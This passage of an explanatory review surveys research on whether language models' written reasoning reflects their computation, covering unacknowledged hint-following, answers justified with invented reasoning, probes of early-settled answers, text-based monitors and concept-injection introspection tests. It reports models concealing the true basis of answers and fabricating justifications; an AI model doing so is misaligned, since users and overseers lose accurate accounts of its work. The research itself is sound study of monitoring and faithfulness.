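Whether a model mentions a hint can also vary from one attempt to the next. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an omission may show only that an explanation is incomplete, since any short text has to leave out most of a model's computation. They sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses that followed the hint would mention it. With 16 responses and a professor's hint, the chance was nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for two small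 Llama models. When the hint was hidden in metadata or in black squares beside the options, more attempts made little difference for any of the three models.

The chance of at least one mention rises with the number of attempts even if each attempt is usually silent. If a model mentions a hint with probability p each time, independently, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each response has probability p = 0.13 of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of k = 16 independent responses mentions it is 89%. But a user normally reads one response, which would leave out the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions were just luck, the chance of getting at least one should grow similarly with k for every type of hint. The curves differ, but this could also be because p is moderate for professor hints and close to zero for metadata hints. The result is good evidence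 that Gemma can mention the professor, and that a single response without a mention doesn't show that it can't.

### Thinking text and the visible answer

Reasoning models produce a long "thinking" text and then an answer for the user. Many applications hide or shorten the thinking text. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases in which one of 12 models had followed a hint, and searched both texts for words related to the hint. The words appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

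The share of cases with hint words only in the thinking text varied widely by model. It was 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, never used a hint word in its 819 visible answers. By type of hint, the thinking-only share was 72.2% for consistency, 62.7% for unauthorised access, 56.2% for the grader, 55.4% for metadata and 38.7% for the professor.

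These figures probably overstate how often the thinking text acknowledged a hint. The search terms included "consistent" for the consistency hint and "source" for the metadata hint, and both words could easily appear in thousands of words of ordinary reasoning. The Sonnet judge found open reliance on the consistency hint in only 35.5% of cases. Some answers also hit a length limit before finishing, although Young estimates that this added at most about three percentage points to the overall figure of 55.4%.

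Young also read more than 60 cases to see how the visible answer left out the hint. Most often, the visible answer was just a letter. On one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash derived the answer A in its thinking text, cited the answer key's C, and switched to C. The user saw only "C", which omits the reason for the answer but doesn't give a false one.

Two other patterns are more misleading. On a medical question about diabetes and urinary catheters, Step-3.5-Flash's answer cited "the provided answer key" without revealing that the prompt described the key as coming from unauthorised access. DeepSeek R1's answer to the same question was even more misleading. Its thinking text had given a reason to prefer B, but it chose the hinted answer, D, and its visible answer justified D with a mechanism involving diluted urine that appeared nowhere in its thinking text.

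In the most suggestive example, GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its thinking text, "I will not explicitly state 'D is false' in the final reasoning", and gave the reason as avoiding confusion. Young calls such notes direct evidence that the model planned what to conceal. The sentence does show planning, but it is about whether D is true, not about the hint, and a writer could make the same plan just to tidy up an explanation. Young doesn't report how common such notes were.

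Newer models still follow hints without mentioning them. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested 11 models from six families, including Claude Opus 4.8. The models followed simple hints without acknowledging them at well above the baseline rate, but followed hints that required computation at close to the baseline rate. On one biology question, Opus 4.8 concluded that the answer should be A, then continued, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." This sentence shows that the model had settled on D before it had an argument, though it doesn't mention a hint. The newest closed models are often harder to test because several developers release only a summary of the reasoning, which can omit a hint that the full text mentions.

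### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Hint experiments check whether the written reasoning leaves something out, but not whether the model needed that reasoning to reach its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats these as separate requirements. Reasoning can be necessary for an answer and still omit a part of the prompt that affected it. It can also fit the answer perfectly without having helped to produce it.

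To test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, researchers change the reasoning and have the model answer again. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, or paraphrased it. If the model gives the same answer after losing half its reasoning, it probably didn't need the missing half. If it ignores an inserted mistake, it may not be following its written reasoning. Paraphrasing tests whether the answer depends on the exact wording as well as the meaning. The answers depended on the reasoning considerably more in some tasks than in others.

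*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* suggests that a low score on such tests may reflect a model's accuracy. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything will keep its answer when researchers delete the reasoning, so a more capable model can look less faithful because the questions are easy for it.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual steps without editing them. They stopped a response after each step, generated 50 new continuations, and counted how many reached the original final answer. The importance of a step is then

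importance = P(same answer after the step) − P(same answer before it)

In one geometry problem, two steps looked almost identical because both suggested checking for an error. The first changed nothing, but the second exposed a wrong sign in a point's coordinates and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

When Qwen3-1.7B solved mathematics problems with its thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points, and the share was even lower with thinking mode on. Language models that judged the text were bad at finding these steps. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training helped the judges find the steps that led to wrong answers, but on correct solutions they still reached only 10% to 20% of that maximum.

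A step with no measured importance can still be logically necessary. If a model will almost certainly calculate 7 × 8 = 56 next, writing it down doesn't change the expected answer, even though the solution depends on it. The experiment therefore shows that people and other models can't easily tell from the text where the answer was decided, but not that 98% of the reasoning is unnecessary.

### Hints that work through the reasoning

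A hint can influence a model's reasoning without appearing in it. Zaman and Srivastava separated this influence from the hint's direct effect by pairing the prompt with the hint with reasoning written without it, and vice versa. Suppose a model gives the hinted option a 10% probability with the original question and its original reasoning. If adding the hint to the question but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If the original question with the reasoning written after seeing the hint gives 35%, the indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 25 points.

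For a professor's hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three small models, even though the researchers had selected reasoning that didn't mention the hint. For metadata, the direct effect was generally larger. In many settings, replacing the selected reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers. The model that checked for mentions of the hint found only 31% of them, but the three-dot result held when the researchers kept only texts without any words from the hint.

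*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* reports a similar experiment with a 14-billion-parameter version of R1. The researchers took reasoning that never mentioned the hint but reached the wrong answer it suggested, copied the first few sentences into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model reached the wrong answer. The hint had apparently influenced the reasoning in small ways throughout, such as which facts the model recalled and whether it went back to correct itself. Even leading models often agreed with the reasoning when asked to find its flaw.

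Another result from Du and colleagues seems to conflict with this one, but both can be correct. They gave Qwen3-1.7B stories about personal conflicts and asked it who was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer, compared with 15% when there was a hint. But in this experiment they kept the hint in the prompt while they generated continuations. If the hint already makes an answer almost certain, no later step can make it much more likely. The copying experiment took the hint away, so it could measure how much of the hint's influence remained in the text.

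### When the task requires written reasoning

The hints in most of these studies are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based its reply to Anthropic on this point in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It argued that if a model has to work something out in writing, the text should contain at least traces of that work.

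METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve, together with clues to the answers. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, and others hid it in a calculation or a riddle. To see which clues required written reasoning, METR measured how much probability each model gave to the right answer when it wrote no reasoning.

METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that a model couldn't use without written reasoning. It counted a model as faithful if the model either showed how it had worked out the clue or mentioned that it was using one, a standard METR calls *relaxed faithfulness*. Models plausibly failed this standard in only three runs. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model can claim that it saw the numbers in a dream, calculate 23 and pass, because the calculation is visible. Under a stricter standard that required models to acknowledge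 the clue, they weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues.

Someone monitoring a model may be able to tell from its written reasoning whether it used a clue. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the cases where the model had used a clue, and correctly reported no clue use in 96.2% of runs without one. It still detected about 99% when the clue was so simple that the model didn't need to reason about it.

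These rates would be less impressive if the behaviour were rare. Among 100,000 runs, 100 of them with a clue, the detector would catch about 99 but also raise roughly 3,800 false alarms. The task also made detection easier than it might be elsewhere, since a correct answer to a very hard problem stands out when the reasoning contains no solution. METR used an unnatural prompt to get the models to follow the clues, which they otherwise often ignored. That prompt may have made the models more likely to discuss the clues, although the results held up under modest pressure from other prompts intended to make them hide their reasoning.

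METR's result and the hint experiments are compatible because a model can leave out a hint like "the professor said C" more easily than a long calculation that it has to write down to reach the answer. Whether it could do more of that calculation in its activations is a separate question.

### Concealment, habit or ignorance?

Leaving out a hint could count as strategic dishonesty, because the definition includes hiding what a model represents as true. The first of the four conditions would then require the model to represent that the hint decided its answer, not just the hint itself. If a hint made many small differences to the reasoning, the model may have no representation of their combined effect, and the omission would be due to ignorance. This is most plausible when neither the thinking text nor the answer mentions the hint. Thinking text that defers to an answer key is better evidence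 that the model represents the hint's role, but only a study of activations could test the condition directly, because thinking text is still output.

The second condition is that the model uses this representation. A switched answer shows that the hint had an effect, but not that anything inside the model represents that effect and influences what it writes. The third condition is that the model's text departs from what it represents, which is clearer in some cases than in others. An answer of just "C" omits the reason, while R1's story about diluted urine gives a different reason. That makes R1's story a better candidate for deception, though confabulation would produce the same text.

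Many of the omissions could be habits learned in training. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* points out that mentioning a simple hint usually doesn't help a model reach its answer, so training for accuracy does little to encourage it. Young suggests that the difference between the thinking text and the visible answer also comes mainly from training that rewards only the final answer. The prompt in those experiments told the models to select exactly one answer, so a single letter is a fairly natural reply.

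None of these studies changed what a model would gain by hiding the hint, so they can't establish the fourth condition. Comparing types of hint gives only indirect evidence. If models concealed whatever looked bad, they should be least open about unauthorised access. In Anthropic's study, R1 was least open about it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned those hints more often than average. The open-weight models acknowledged them more often than any other kind. In their visible answers, however, the open-weight models left out unauthorised access more often than the professor's suggestion. They left out their own supposed earlier answer more often still, though they had little apparent reason to hide it.

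A better test would keep the question and the hint the same and change only the consequences of admitting that the hint was used. For example, one prompt could tell the model that users welcome outside help, and another that they will reject any answer based on it. That warning might also stop some models from following the hint. Dhoot therefore distinguishes how often a model follows a hint from how often it conceals a hint it followed. Only a rise in the second rate would point to concealment.

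## What do a model's activations show while it writes its reasoning?

Hint experiments can show that something in the prompt affected an answer without appearing in the reasoning, but they can't show what the model computed between the prompt and the answer. For that, researchers have to compare the text with the model's activations. In one case, they found that a model had derived a step of a calculation from the answer its user had suggested. Larger studies have found that, on easy questions, researchers could often identify the final answer from the activations long before it appeared in the text.

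### A calculation done backwards

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one problem, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user mentioned having worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude cannot directly calculate such a cosine. In its working, it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

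The text doesn't reveal where the 0.8 came from. In radians, the cosine of 23423 is about 0.755, so 0.8 could have been a good guess. To trace its origin, the researchers used an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps between one prompt and one output token. They build it in four stages:

1. They replace the model's MLPs with a transcoder, which for Claude had 30 million features.
2. They add correction terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong, and copy the attention patterns from the original model.
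3. They calculate how strongly each active feature pushes later features and the output token up or down.
4. They remove the weak connections and group features with similar meanings.

In the graph for the cosine problem, a path ran from the "4" in the user's message through features for "5" and "divide by 5" to features for "4 ÷ 5 = 0.8", and then to features that promote writing an 8. Claude had apparently divided the suggested answer by 5 and written the result as the value of the cosine.

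The graph describes a replacement model, so the researchers checked it by suppressing features in Claude itself. Suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the output away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's written steps consistently ended at the new one. When the problem instead needed the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, the graph showed Claude working from 64. Changing the suggestion in that case made Claude second-guess itself, but it still reached the right answer.

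This is strong evidence about one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present successful cases. They also started with a clear guess about what they would find. The graph doesn't explain why Claude used the suggestion at all, because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

Lindsey and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and the text does misreport where the 0.8 came from. But they found no sign that Claude had calculated the real cosine and then written something else. Confabulation describes the case better than strategic dishonesty, because Claude made up a number that let the next step work. The number was not random, though, because Claude was working toward a particular answer.

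### Final answers that appear early in the activations

An attribution graph covers one output token, while a reasoning model may write thousands. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, therefore asked how early they could predict a model's final answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, cut the reasoning off at many points, and compared three predictions:

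- An *attention probe* reads the activations of all the tokens so far, learns which to weight most, and predicts the model's final choice. Ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than chance.
- *Forced answering* makes the model choose an option immediately.
- A *text monitor*, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the reasoning so far and names the option the model has settled on, or replies "N/A" if it hasn't settled.

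On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On the graduate-level questions in GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise the difference by comparing how fast the accuracies rise:

performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

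Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over the course of the reasoning, and the monitor's from 35% to 95%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.60, so the score is the difference, 0.50. If both rise from 30% to 90%, the score is 0. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The gap between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 and 0.227.

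One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability above 90% before R1 had written any reasoning. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text *performative* because it reads like an attempt to find an answer the model already has.

Text of this kind can be useful, though the word suggests a show. On a question about a line of Python code, the probe's confidence in one option reached 90% after R1 had gone through every choice. R1's text then brought up a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. So the model's answer may not be final even when the probe's confidence reaches 90%.

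The comparison also favours the probe, which only had to predict the option the model would choose, while the monitor had to wait until the model committed to one in its text. On an easy question, a well-informed person could often make that prediction from the question alone. Forced answering is better evidence that R1 had the answer available, but a model can still benefit from checking an answer it already has.

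Written hesitation also seems to be related to the probe's confidence. In responses where that confidence never fell below 90%, R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation in 2.0% of its steps, compared with 4.5% in other responses. The timing of these moments varied with the model and with the length of the window the researchers examined. On MMLU-Redux, R1's reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's prediction, but GPT-OSS's tended to come before them.

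### Forecasts that change when the reasoning doesn't

A model may answer a knowledge question from memory, but a forecast depends more on evidence in the prompt, so researchers can remove a piece of evidence and see what changes. In July 2026, Sarfati and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter forecasting model whose calibration they had studied. They removed news articles from its prompts one at a time and averaged three forecasts for each version.

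In 460 of 1,303 removals, the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the original prompt. Some of the 107 may be due to chance, because an average of three forecasts can move by five points without any change in the evidence. The wording comparison is also based on overlap in words and characters, which can miss a change of emphasis.

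Adding evidence gave a very different result. The researchers inserted a misleading article into the prompts for 489 questions. The model accepted the article's claims and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, and accepted them without mentioning the article on only 2.5%. The percentages from the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the model's reasoning can't mention an article that is missing from the prompt.

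Sarfati and colleagues then used a probe trained to predict whether a forecast would be right. Across both experiments, the probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 83.6% of cases. For the 107 removals that left the reasoning unchanged, the figure was 78.5%. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a "lie detector", which overstates the result. The probe detects that a forecast has changed, but the two stated probabilities already show that. It doesn't identify the article responsible, or show that the model represents the article's influence and leaves it out of the written reasoning.

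To see how much of a forecast was settled before any reasoning, the researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family an empty reasoning block and made it answer at once. They read the probabilities of its immediate answers from a single pass through the network. On 67% of the test questions, the immediate answer matched the one the model gave most often after full reasoning. On two sets of questions from another news source, the figures were 64% and 56%.

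These are free-text answers, and even full reasoning doesn't always lead to the same one. When the researchers sampled the 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly, at most about 66% of its answers to a question agreed with the most common answer, so a 67% match is closer than it sounds. Reasoning also barely changed the larger model's stated confidence and raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

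### When the answer depends on the written steps

If a model has effectively settled on its answer, an error in the written reasoning shouldn't change it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on three fairly small models. They took reasoning that had led to a right answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. The change might turn a 2 into a 7, or insert a claim that a wrong option was clearly correct. They then counted how often the model ended with a wrong answer:

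| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Errors spread more where the task is harder for Gemma, which normally gets 86.5% of GSM8K questions right and 57.9% of those in BIG-Bench Hard. Differences between the tests could explain some of this, but the pattern also appears within MMLU, where the format and the types of change stay the same. There, Gemma ended with a wrong answer in 7.5% of cases on high-school psychology and 53.7% on global facts. Changing a number caused a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on harder, multi-step arithmetic.

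The R1 version, which learned from a reasoning model's output, resisted the errors much better, and its rates don't consistently follow difficulty. Jia and Mu attribute this to a habit of checking its own work. They kept only its longer reasoning texts, which makes its figures harder to compare.

The rates for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high, because the automatic scoring sometimes marked right answers wrong. In a random sample of Gemma's responses, human annotators found that the error had carried through in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. That is still more than the 15% they found on MMLU and the 0% on GSM8K. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model followed the false step, since any disturbance might lead it to a wrong answer. But responses with wrong answers did reuse more of the inserted wording.

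Jia and Mu measure whether the written reasoning constrains the answer, which is different from whether it describes the computation. When Gemma ignores a planted error on an easy problem, it must have another way to reach the answer, but its original reasoning may still have accurately described how it got there the first time.

They also found that a linear probe on Gemma's activations could predict with 79.4% accuracy whether the model would ignore an error, about 12 points better than always guessing the more common outcome. But in 726 attempts, steering along the direction of a similar probe for wrong answers never made Gemma follow an error it had ignored. As with several probes for confidence, the researchers could predict the behaviour from the activations but not control it.

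These results and those in *Reasoning Theater* come from different methods, but both suggest that written reasoning matters more when a question is hard for the model. DeepSeek-R1 answers MMLU questions mostly from recall, while Llama 3.1 8B finds them much harder. Boppana and colleagues found the same trend within the R1 family. In the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance on MMLU-Redux and improved mainly in the second half of the reasoning.

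### Turning activations into words

Predicting an answer from activations doesn't show whether the reasoning on the way to it matches the text. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, try to compare the two by translating activations into words. They use the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates how a small change in an activation h at layer ℓ would change the final activations at that position and later ones, on average over ordinary text. A matrix Jₗ holds these estimates, and the lens calculates

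word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(Jₗ × h))

Here norm rescales the result, W is the matrix the model normally uses to score each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lens therefore shows which words a middle-layer activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

Wang and colleagues divided each piece of reasoning into phases and tracked these internal words across layers and phases. They placed the words the model wrote on the same scale. On one set of questions, the internal and written words followed more similar trends when the reasoning was labeled "faithful", especially near the end.

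To build a detector, they paired faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same question and found the words that best separated the two sets of activations. For Qwen3, the words linked to faithful reasoning were mostly about the context of the question and, later, checking, while those linked to unfaithful reasoning were mostly about explaining and reporting. They then used a simple classifier to judge new reasoning by how closely its activations aligned with the words linked to faithful reasoning.

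The classifier's score is its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on faithful reasoning and its accuracy on unfaithful reasoning. Guessing gives 0.5. Over five datasets, the classifier averaged 0.749 for Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama 3.1, while the best competing methods averaged 0.655 and 0.644. A language model that judged Qwen3's written reasoning averaged 0.575.

The activations contain information that the judge didn't get from the text. But the classifier doesn't measure disagreement between text and activations, because all its inputs come from the activations. It may have learned to detect something that often accompanies unfaithful reasoning, such as confusion over a difficult question. Wang and colleagues also didn't intervene on the activations to test whether the differences they found affect what the model writes.

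### Why text and computation differ without a motive

A transformer's components do much of their work in parallel, but written reasoning presents one step at a time, so writing it requires choosing which parts of that work to include and in what order.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph showed a route from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento", so the model does use this route. But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues call such parallel mechanisms "the rule, not the exception". If Claude explained that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, its statements would be true but would leave out part of the computation.

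A second route also means a written step can be wrong without affecting the answer. This may be why Gemma so often ignored planted errors on easy problems.

A model can also form a representation of a word well before writing it, or only afterwards. When Claude wrote rhyming couplets, features for a possible last word, such as "rabbit", were often active before it began the line, and they influenced the words leading up to it. But when asked to combine the initials of four words, Claude produced the letters of "BOMB" through separate processes and apparently had no representation of the whole word until it had written it.

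Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, don't require written reasoning to mention every internal computation. They ask for four things:

- *Causal relevance*: changing a step should affect the conclusion.
- *Causal dependence*: the conclusion should come from the stated reasoning and not from something else.
- *Completeness*: the reasoning should include every important cause of the answer.
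- *Soundness*: the steps should follow proper standards of reasoning. Barez and colleagues apply this one less strictly, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

By these criteria, some failures are more serious than others. A model that justifies a suggested answer with invented working gives a false account. One that calculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change, gives a partly wrong account of how it reached a right answer. Barez and colleagues call the text "lossy, not false" when a model uses a hidden shortcut alongside the steps it describes, which can happen even in simple addition.

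Training a model to give right answers does little to close these gaps. Boppana and colleagues point out that such training tends to keep the text relevant and mostly true, but gives the model little incentive to write briefly or to state that it has already chosen an option. Ordinary training can therefore produce a long account of an early decision, without any aim to mislead the reader.

The omissions still matter to people who treat the written reasoning as a record of the computation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on written reasoning from 2024 and 2025, and 21.7% relied on it as such a record for their methods or safety claims.

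### Computation without written steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before it produces a token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares written reasoning to notes on a scratchpad. The model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back as input, and continues from there. This explains why the answer depends more on the written reasoning when a problem is too hard for the model to finish in one pass.

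Recent frontier models can solve harder problems without written steps than earlier models could. *Recurrent depth*, which runs activations through the same layers several times before the model writes a token, could let models solve even harder ones this way. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI used the technique in part of Astra, and that its researchers say they limited it to keep the model's reasoning legible.

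According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. The company says it didn't intend this change and that Astra doesn't do its thinking in a hidden layer instead.

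## Can a model observe its own internal states well enough to report them?

If a model follows a hint and then gives a different reason for its answer, that explanation is a lie only if the computation that produced it had access to the hint's effect on the answer. Without that access, the model can only confabulate, by guessing or by repeating what people usually say in such cases.

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people, too, often give plausible but false explanations of their own behaviour.

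### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers found a simple case in 2025, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum as "near 92", using features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other computed only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

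When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but the graph for that prompt showed the same two parallel paths as before.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, which describe carrying the one. But it learned to add by predicting the right digits, and no text described the internal procedure that training would produce. Nothing in training required Claude's explanation to match that procedure.

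Claude also had no obvious reason to hide how it adds, so confabulation describes its false account much better than lying does. But this is one example, and Claude may have treated "how did you get that?" as a request to justify the sum. The example therefore doesn't show that Claude could never give a true account.

### What would count as introspection?

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study that Anthropic first released in October 2025, sets four criteria for a self-report:

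- *Accuracy*: the report is true.
- *Grounding*: the report depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but it may simply have learned the sentence in training.
- *Internality*: the state affects the report by a route that doesn't pass through the model's earlier text. If a model has written three sentences about the sea and then reports a preoccupation with the sea, any reader could have told it the same.
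- *Metacognitive representation*: the model represents a fact about its own state before it reports it. Suppose researchers steer a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" because that is how people answer, and then write "love" because of the steering, without having represented anything about itself.

Claude's account of its addition already fails on accuracy. Lindsey's experiments test the first three criteria and provide only indirect evidence for the fourth.

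Other researchers compare the model with an outside observer. As *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains, people know whether they are hungry without watching their own behavior, and philosophers call this *privileged access*. A model with privileged access to a state should report it better than a second model that sees only the same text.

Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could identify its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) found that other models judged the temperature just as well when given the prompt and the sentence. The model's reports followed the style of the sentence more than the actual setting, so they could be accurate without meeting the internality criterion.

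### Injecting a concept

To test grounding, a researcher has to know what is in the model's activations, and the surest way is to put it there. Lindsey's method, *concept injection*, is a form of steering:

1. Record the activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for other words. The difference represents "bread".
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials.
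3. Add the "bread" vector to the residual stream, starting just before the question and continuing through the reply.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

The model had to report an injection before it mentioned the concept, and then name the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text.

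Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words, at the best injection strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey compared nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but capability didn't strongly predict performance among the others. None of the nine reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Base models often reported injections that hadn't happened, and overall they performed no better than chance.

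The same vectors didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose normal answer was "no", which suggests that the injection didn't simply make the model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey also invited Opus 4.1 to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, so it didn't need to claim an injection to talk about bread. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

Even so, the model usually failed. In one trial with the "ocean" vector, it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The prompt's explanation also helped a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. Successful replies often added details the experiment could not check, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

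Another experiment tested a model's reports about its own intentions. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, and the model later called the word an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its report therefore depended on its earlier activations and not only on the text. The report was still wrong, because Lindsey had inserted the word, so a report can depend on internal states and be inaccurate.

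### Detecting a change without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one. In the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, counting only usable replies. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time in any layer.

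When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" in 74.8% of cases. The wrong guesses didn't resemble the injected concept, as they should have if the model could partly observe what the researchers had injected. The right guesses also came later in the reply than the wrong ones. When the researchers stopped steering before the reply began, Qwen detected about as many injections but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially after injections in later layers. Steering during the reply had probably pushed the right word into it, as in Lindsey's "love" example. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

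Their controls also weaken the evidence for detection. In many layers, Qwen reported an injection into another model as often as one into itself. Under one strong injection, it claimed in 29% of cases to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. In some layers, however, it reported injections into itself clearly more often than it made any of these false claims, and the case for detection depends on those layers.

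Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. Some features in later layers promote the answer "No" by default. An injection activates many earlier features, each sensitive to a different kind of change, and these suppress the "No" features. When the researchers reset the "No" features to their normal activity during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Resetting the features that most promoted "Yes" made no meaningful difference, which is evidence against a simple bias towards "Yes".

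The ability seems to come from post-training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released a copy from each training stage, began to distinguish the two cases only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on good answers alone didn't have this effect.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models detect. Lindsey's design can't distinguish a model that detects altered activations from one that detects only that something is unusual, because both conditions hold in exactly the same trials. The researchers added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported injections in these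 trials too. When the researchers offered "textual manipulation" as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

Singh and colleagues compare this to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold. Such a program would detect many injections without representing anything about itself. They accept that a system could observe an abnormal state without knowing its cause, so the confusion doesn't prove that models lack introspection. But to report why it chose an answer, a model would need to do far more than detect that something is unusual.

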